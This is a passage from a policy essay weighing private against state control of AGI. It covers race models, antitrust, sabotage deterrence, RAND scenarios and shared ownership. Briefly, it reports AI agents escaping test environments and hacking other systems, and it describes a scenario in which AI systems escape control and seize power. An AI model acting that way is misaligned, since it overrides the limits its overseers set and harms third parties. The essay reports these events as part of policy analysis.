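- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

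In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

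*s* = μ / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses *s* = 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, *s* = 1 and there is no risk.

The paper has two other versions of its model, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

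| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk here. More information usually does too, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival will cut its precautions to stay ahead. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five if μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5. Only weak teams gamble in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

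These percentages show a problem with merging developers into national projects, though they aren't forecasts. Suppose that five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two state projects, one American and one Chinese, with an enmity of 1. If every team knew the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall only from 45% to 42%. Having fewer teams would help, but the extra hostility would cancel most of the benefit.

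The finding about information complicates the case for making developers more open. Publishing each company's progress would help governments and the public, but it could also show competitors how close the race is. Inspectors who reported privately to a government would reveal less to competitors.

The model favours a single team because it assumes that cutting precautions to win is the only cause of disasters. A team with no competitors would therefore take every precaution and never fail. A real project without competitors could still fail through incompetence, or because nobody knew how to make AGI safe. The model also counts any AI that its builders control as a success, even if they use it to set up a dictatorship, the outcome Hadshar and Davidson fear most.

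Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that some safety work also makes AI more useful. If customers preferred safer models, a team could take precautions without falling behind.

### Whether competition will last

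The number of developers may change without any government decision. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their study of the AI market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on GPT-4, together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding.

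Competition also lowered prices. OpenAI reduced the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies with nearly identical products undercut each other until none of them profits from an additional sale.

Prices that low don't cover the cost of training. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on compute for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, training a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Once a developer has paid for training, it can serve another customer cheaply and adapt the same model to medicine, law or programming. The biggest developers can therefore spread their costs over the most customers,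 which makes it hard for small developers to survive.

Korinek and Vipra argue that competition could fail if one company comes to dominate the market, or if companies that control chips, data or popular products use them to favour their own models. Google already has all three, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. Competitors can also disappear without a formal takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology.

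So far the market seems able to support more than one leading developer. Anthropic and OpenAI together now bring in about $118 billion a year, and Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 3% of its revenue. Investors are evidently willing to fund several attempts at AGI, but they might stop if one company pulled so far ahead that the others had little chance of earning the money back.

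AI-assisted research is the most likely way for one developer to pull ahead, especially if it kept its best model for its own use. But the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic may not be unique to that company. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If so, every leading developer gets some of the benefit and the market may stay competitive, though the race would be faster and more dangerous.

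Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much "effective compute" as its best, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips. If chips and algorithms together raised effective compute about 12-fold a year, a tenfold gap would be about 11 months of progress. During an intelligence explosion the gap might be only weeks, but the rule would still limit the leader's advantage in capability. However, each sale of weights would give spies another place to steal them.

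### Who gets access

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that forecasts of large economic gains from AI assume broad access to powerful, affordable tools, and that this access depends largely on competition. A single project would have less reason to provide such access. It might sell AI to fund itself, as one LessWrong reader suggests, but at monopoly prices. It could also charge high prices for an older model while using a much better one itself to plan, invent and strengthen its position.

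Developers that are behind have the strongest reason to be generous. When Meta entered the market in February 2023 with a model clearly worse than the best, it gave the weights away because few people would have paid for them. Meta earned its money from advertising, so this cost it little. Chinese developers have since attracted customers around the world with open-weight models. Without competitors close behind the leaders, people who can't pay the leaders' prices would probably have to wait much longer for good AI.

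Competition among developers protects a foreign country from being cut off by a government only if the developers answer to different governments. Brazil could turn to Google if Anthropic refused to serve it, but Washington could forbid both companies to sell there. Washington couldn't stop Brazil from using a Chinese model whose weights were already on Brazilian computers. Six American developers may therefore give Brazil less security than one American developer and one Chinese developer.

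Competition also reduces a company's leverage over its own government. The Department of War's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI showed that a company with competitors can't force the military to accept its terms, but also that its refusal to take part in something harmful may achieve little. Having several developers therefore protects the public better from an abusive company than from an abusive government, unless most of the developers refuse to take part in the government's abuses.

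### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Companies that want to stop racing could agree to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan for "pacing" AI. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach a deal with China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on alignment.

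Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators, but the limits on progress would need an agreement among competitors. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the resulting lawsuit (2026).

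Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in California. They claim the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than the companies would if they were competing, which would leave subscribers with worse products. As Huamani explains, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a joint slowdown.

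The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Courts don't usually infer one merely because competitors say or do similar things, and companies are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Replies on social media are weak evidence of a conspiracy. A signed pact to delay new models would be much easier to challenge.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such a pact might be illegal whatever its purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output regardless of the reasons, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

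Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger the public, and held that the Sherman Act doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to be willing to advise it to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

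The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the inspections and penalties that would make it work are also evidence of an agreement.

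The scope of the waiver Amodei needs therefore depends on what he wants companies to discuss. Sharing test methods is fairly safe legally. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is much closer to what cartels do.

The government already has one way to grant permission. The Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used it during the pandemic in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. An agreement to produce less of something would be an unusual use of the act, and a president who wanted to race China might not approve it.

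Critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect Anthropic. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a rule Anthropic already follows costs it nothing extra, but gives it an advantage once governments impose the rule on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's current revenue, but it would ruin most start-ups. Applying the rules only to the largest training runs would answer much of this objection, because a company that can pay for such a run can also afford an evaluator.

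Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, but only those within reach of American courts. If American developers slowed to half their usual pace and Chinese developers didn't, a four-month lead would be gone in eight months.

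## How rivals and allies respond

Foreign governments may not care much whether a company or the US government controls an American AGI, because a company's independence would reassure them only if they believed it was real.

### Whether rivals see a company or a country

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Google owned DeepMind, and no government had directed its work. Yet Chinese military researchers who wrote about DeepMind "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities", according to a 2025 thesis quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

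Rivals who suspect ties between an AI company and its government might be wrong, but Patell and Guest note that they might also be right, since a government can buy the company's AI and may grow closer to the company later. Foreign governments now have stronger evidence of such ties, including the American military's reported use of Claude in Venezuela and the Iran war. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

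Chinese regulators already treat some American companies as possible tools of Washington. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after members of Congress proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia said the chips had none. China's own system may encourage this suspicion. Beijing has pushed its armed forces to work more closely with civilian firms, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and officials who expect such cooperation from Alibaba may assume that Google cooperates with the American military too.

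American officials also treat private Chinese companies as serving the state. Asia Times reports that the Pentagon has put Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on its list of companies that support the Chinese military, though none of them is state-owned. An article in War on the Rocks disagrees, arguing that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, with developers fighting ruinous price wars and provinces backing rival companies.

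The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by an American company. Anthropic's refusal of the US military's terms gives them some reason for doubt, although the military had a replacement supplier within hours.

Military researchers' writings about a Go program are limited evidence of how China's leaders would act in a crisis. Still, private control of AGI would probably reduce a rival's fear only a little, and this effect would shrink as AI became more useful in war.

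### The security dilemma

When one country arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and everyone can end up worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is most severe when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is a serious problem with a technology as general as AI.

American developers race each other for customers, but to Beijing this can look like a national effort to get ahead of China. The US government can't easily calm China by slowing down, because private companies are the ones racing. It could order a state project to slow down, but a state project would look more threatening from the start.

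Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: either country could lose, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. War could start in several ways. A government falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the leadership, is a precedent. Officials can count planes and missiles but not AI, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its defences.

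It isn't clear that China is racing to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has let Nvidia sell China powerful H200 chips. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans almost entirely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. However, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American institute that studies China, warns against assuming that the Communist Party is indifferent to AGI. It says the state builds computing centres and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

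Both could be right, since a government can want AGI without racing to build superintelligence. But if China's leaders believe the United States is racing, they may feel they have to race too.

### Speeding up and stealing

A rival's most obvious response is to build its own AGI faster. RAND has modelled this choice as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks of hurrying. The choice can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country earns one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

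The result changes if racing endangers everyone. Suppose each country that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. Racing alone now gives a country 2 points, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. If the other country races, joining it gives −3, while holding back gives −2. Each country therefore does best by holding back, whatever the other does, provided it believes in the risk.

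Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and first strikes all make this problem worse. Adding the accumulating dangers of misuse and loss of control to the model could make cooperation possible.

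State control makes a rival more likely to speed up its own AI development. Pavel, Ke and colleagues expected in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023) that an American takeover of AI development could lead other governments to start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. The effect on China would be smaller now than it might have been in 2023, because China already supports its own developers.

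*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Chinese officials with the same belief might react the same way.

China could also let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might expect to make better use of AGI than the country that invented it. They would then have good reason to spy and little reason to attack. Private control makes theft more likely to succeed if companies protect their model weights less well than a government would. But a state project that kept every spy out would remove one of a rival's less violent ways to catch up.

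### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could be a source of stability. In their view, a country building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they won't wait for it to finish. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by trying for a monopoly.

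*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper predicts that an American "Superintelligence Manhattan Project" would probably lead to extreme escalation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, accepts that this kind of deterrence would slow both sides down and so avoid many of the dangers of a race. But it questions how vulnerable a large government-backed project would be to hackers. AI might also make surveillance good enough to catch saboteurs. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

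Another weakness of MAIM is that a government has to act before a rival builds superintelligence, relying on whatever its spies can find out, so it could easily strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A government that promises to retaliate for a nuclear attack, by contrast, will know when one has happened.

The threat to hit back in kind may not deter the country that is behind. Mueller compares that country to a chess player who is glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If China and the United States both lost their best data centres, China might consider that a good trade. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse and convince China that it would risk a bigger war over a damaged data centre.

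Private control makes covert sabotage easier because companies hire widely, rent hardware from each other and connect their models to millions of customers. Damaging a company is also less provocative than damaging a government laboratory. But several American developers have data centres in many places, and a saboteur would have to stop all of them. A single state project would give a rival a stronger motive for sabotage and fewer targets.

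### Attack

Governments have considered and carried out this kind of attack before. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping, but they let China test its bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but the United States and China both could now.

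Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over research that looks harmless, especially if its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. But a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion happening in its rival's country, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but this would reassure only leaders who believe it.

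Patell and Guest put the decision into a formula. Let *c* be what a war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if the leader used AI to destroy it as an independent state, and *p* the chance that the leader would do so. Waiting costs the rival *pV* on average, so it holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If destruction would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks once *p* passes 10%.

A rival would be unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, whether the United States will get that power, and whether the United States would use it this way. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 20%. Then *p* is 5%, and the rival waits. If the American government took over the leading developer and the rival raised the last figure to 60%, *p* would rise to 15% and the rival would attack. The numbers are invented, but a change of control could matter in this way even if the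 AI stayed the same.

The United States could lower *p* by promising restraint, but AGI might make it so powerful that it could break the promise with almost no consequences. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest suggest supporting the promise with technical and legal limits, such as instructing models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think the United States would still have difficulty reassuring a rival that was certain of American dominance, but the limits might be enough for one that was unsure.

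Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack. The leader can protect its AI with defences, decoys and spare capacity, or even strike first at the weapons that threaten it. It can also threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans. Protection costs a lot up front, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender left exposed. Retaliation works badly against secret attacks, because the victim has to work out who attacked. Reassurance takes time, since a country's reputation changes slowly.

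These methods can also conflict. A country can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Mueller recommends measures that frighten nobody, such as getting better at tracing attacks. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Such restraint is hard under private control, because companies attract investors by promising enormous breakthroughs. They may also resist paying for protection. A government could keep a state project quiet and make it secure, but rivals might find the secrecy as frightening as exaggerated claims.

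A rival seems more likely to attack openly if the state controls AGI, because it would see a hostile government close to a decisive advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding a disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning. That would give a rival less reason to panic, whoever controlled the developers.

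### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures. It arranges them by whether one actor leads AGI development or several compete closely, and by what happens to the power of the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

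| Outcome | Several actors compete | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads**: the United States and its allies adopt AGI fastest and deny rivals chips | **The New '90s**: the United States is over a year ahead and decides who gets access |
| Its adversaries gain | **Cold War 2**: China reaches rough equality with the United States | **Authoritarian Advantage**: China gains, and sells surveillance to other governments |
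| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier**: companies, criminals and other groups gain from cheap AGI | **The AGI Coup**: AI systems escape control and take power themselves |
| Development stops or slows | **The Corked Bottle**: nobody clearly gains from a treaty that both powers quietly evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing**: nobody gains, as fear of an American lead drives China towards war |

Whether companies or governments are in charge affects several of the stories, though it is not one of the two dimensions. In The New '90s, AI finds security flaws more easily than it fixes them, so the American government decides to control development directly. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps pace with attack and companies can spread AGI widely. The balance between attack and defence may therefore affect who ends up in control more than any theory of government does.

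Pavel and colleagues also question how much a lead is worth, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains by using AGI better at home. Its leaders use AI to monitor the population and to get the honest advice that frightened officials won't give them.

### Chips, customers and regulators

Countries without a leading developer can still influence those that have one. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the AI chips themselves. As Pavel and colleagues point out, the United States can't keep chips from China without help from these countries. In principle they could also withhold supplies from the United States, though Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection and would be very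 reluctant to try.

China has leverage too. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, but suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

Supplier countries would probably find it easier to refuse to supply a foreign military project than a company whose customers include their own businesses. But chips already delivered would keep working after new supplies were cut off, so the threat works best well before AGI arrives.

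Regulators have more influence over companies than over governments. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue, but losing its European customers would hurt it much more.

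The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, European regulators may have little power over a model until a company is ready to sell it.

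European governments would have even less say over an American state project than over a private company. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Europe couldn't use access to its market as leverage over a project that sold nothing there. The US government can also protect its companies from foreign rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

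### Allies that can be cut off

An ally that relies on an American company also relies on the American government. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images from the company Maxar while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. Access returned within days, but Ukraine had no say in the decision. Allies could come to depend even more on AI, because customers rebuild their work around it.

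*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that power may concentrate among those who control chips, data centres and models, at the expense of other countries' sovereignty and the EU's in particular. In one ending, called "silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

Under private control, either the company or its host government can cut off an ally's access to AGI, though the company wants to keep a paying customer. Under state control, access becomes a political favour, and the government may ask for troops, trade concessions or votes at the United Nations in return.

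An ally could put the data centres on its own soil, but Washington could still give orders to an American company that ran them. The ally would be safer with a copy of the model on its own computers, as the American military had with Claude. But it would still need the company for newer versions, and both the company and its host government would worry about theft.

Countries that can provide money, electricity or customers can bargain, and private control makes such bargains more likely because companies want these things. The company's home government can still set the terms. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. American officials helped to shape the deal.

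Allies might prefer to join an American project. State control makes this more likely, since only governments can sign a treaty to share AGI. Private control allows looser cooperation. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American models before release because the companies agreed to it. A secret government project might give Britain more access, or shut it out, as Congress did with atomic weapons research in 1946.

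### Where diplomacy stands

The United States is talking to China about safety while restricting its access to computing power. Chinese developers have been using Nvidia chips they couldn't import by renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

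Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule could therefore lengthen America's lead. But it treats private Chinese companies as a national threat, and it could add to the fear of economic strangulation that leads to war in RAND's worst scenario.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. In 2024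 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China took their most practical step in September, when Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might well have blamed the American government. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if the company told Washington what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

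On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China. But the leading developers are companies, so any agreement will have little effect unless governments also bind those companies through domestic law.

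### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would bring the companies into the agreement directly. They consider a treaty limiting AI itself unworkable because inspections would expose so many secrets. Instead, they propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military and civilian AI visibly different. Members might run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build markers into it that civilian models lack.

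Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. This made arms control easier, though neither country did it for that reason.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. They also think a US-China agreement would leave out too many countries and companies. Companies might join a cartel to win government contracts, keep access to big markets and get help with the cost of compliance. Members could impose stricter conditions on everyone else, which would suit countries with a leading developer better than those without one.

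The proposal assumes that the great powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that commercial development will keep breakthroughs visible. The first assumption is consistent with a gap of a few months, but the second looks weaker because Anthropic withheld the evidence for its own acceleration. Separate hardware would also do little to limit a general model, which could move from office work to war planning as soon as someone copied its weights onto a military computer.

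Private control suits a cartel better than state control does, because companies with foreign customers have a commercial reason to show that their products aren't weapons. If governments took over the developers, the same secret projects might do both civilian and military work, and rivals would have good reason to treat all of it as military.

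## Ownership shared among countries

Other countries would have less reason to fear or sabotage an American AGI if they owned part of it. They could buy shares in the company that builds it, or their governments could set up a joint project by treaty.

### Open global investment

In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of their host government, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in those companies.

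For example, he imagines an American company, AGI Corp, with three classes of shares. All earn part of the profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. AGI Corp might sell the others only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and set some Class C shares aside for founders. The US government could then offer voting power to countries that joined its controls on chip exports.

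No country could own more than a set share, perhaps 20%. This limit is generous, since RCA's rules allowed all foreigners combined to own only 20%. Even rivals such as China could buy shares. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, 20% of that company would cost about $300 billion.

The host government could still stop AGI Corp from training or releasing a model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom wants to deter the government from breaking these promises. AGI Corp could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, and put intellectual property in foreign holding companies, as oil and mining firms do when they work in unstable countries. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

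Foreign governments could also hold a kind of kill switch. The data centres would keep running only while enough countries sent them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from any four, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centres down.

Bostrom thinks shares might make China race a little less hard, because it would earn something even if it lost. He doesn't expect them to make China give up its own AI.

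In a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes his model as "basically the status quo", and the world has moved closer to it since. Anthropic and SpaceX listed on the stock market in 2026. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that Singapore's state fund GIC holds 1% of Anthropic, worth about $15 billion at the offer price. Abu Dhabi's MGX, whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had at first refused money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds.

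### The inequality calculation

Share ownership is extremely unequal, which may make this model seem unfair. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that an American state project would be even more unequal.

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly people share something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and almost 1 if one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from the smallest holding to the largest and plot the running total as a share of the whole. This gives the Lorenz curve. If *B* is the area under the curve, then

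*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Americans are about 4.2% of humanity. If they share control of a state project equally and nobody else has any, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high, so *B* is 0.021 and *G* is about 0.96. More generally, if a fraction *p* of humanity shares something equally and the rest have none, *G* is 1 − *p*.

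Nobody has precisely measured the Gini coefficient for world share ownership. Bostrom starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares. The coefficient would be 0.90 to 0.92 if 8–10% of humanity owned all shares in equal parts.

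Bostrom thinks taxes would increase his model's advantage, because governments in many countries would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens. But most of the company's own taxes would go to its host country. An American state project could also choose to share its profits abroad, though foreigners would have no right to them.

### Shares, votes and seizure

The calculation works better for profits than for control, because companies often separate shares from votes. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints and removes its directors, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. At Anthropic, the special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of general votes has no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit. Elon Musk controls about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Mint's *How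 SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.

The Gini coefficient can be recalculated for votes. If a handful of people hold a fraction *v* of the votes, and the rest are spread with a Gini coefficient of *g*, the result is

*G* = 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *g*)

The table assumes that outside shareholders are as unequal as shareholders worldwide.

| Who holds the votes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
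| Shareholders worldwide, one vote per share | 0.90–0.92 |
| Anthropic's founders 50.1%, other shareholders the rest | 0.95–0.96 |
| Americans equally, nobody else | 0.96 |
| Musk 85%, other SpaceX shareholders the rest | 0.99 |

On this measure, voting power at Anthropic is about as unequal as in Bostrom's American state project, so the advantage he found nearly disappears. Even these figures understate how unequal control of the companies is, because anyone with 50.1% of the votes wins every simple majority. GIC's 1% of Anthropic gives it only about half a percent of the general votes.

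Bostrom's own example has the same weakness. Someone with about 0.1% of AGI Corp's shares, all of them Class C, could outvote everyone else if all the other shares were Class A. He says votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model doesn't require it.

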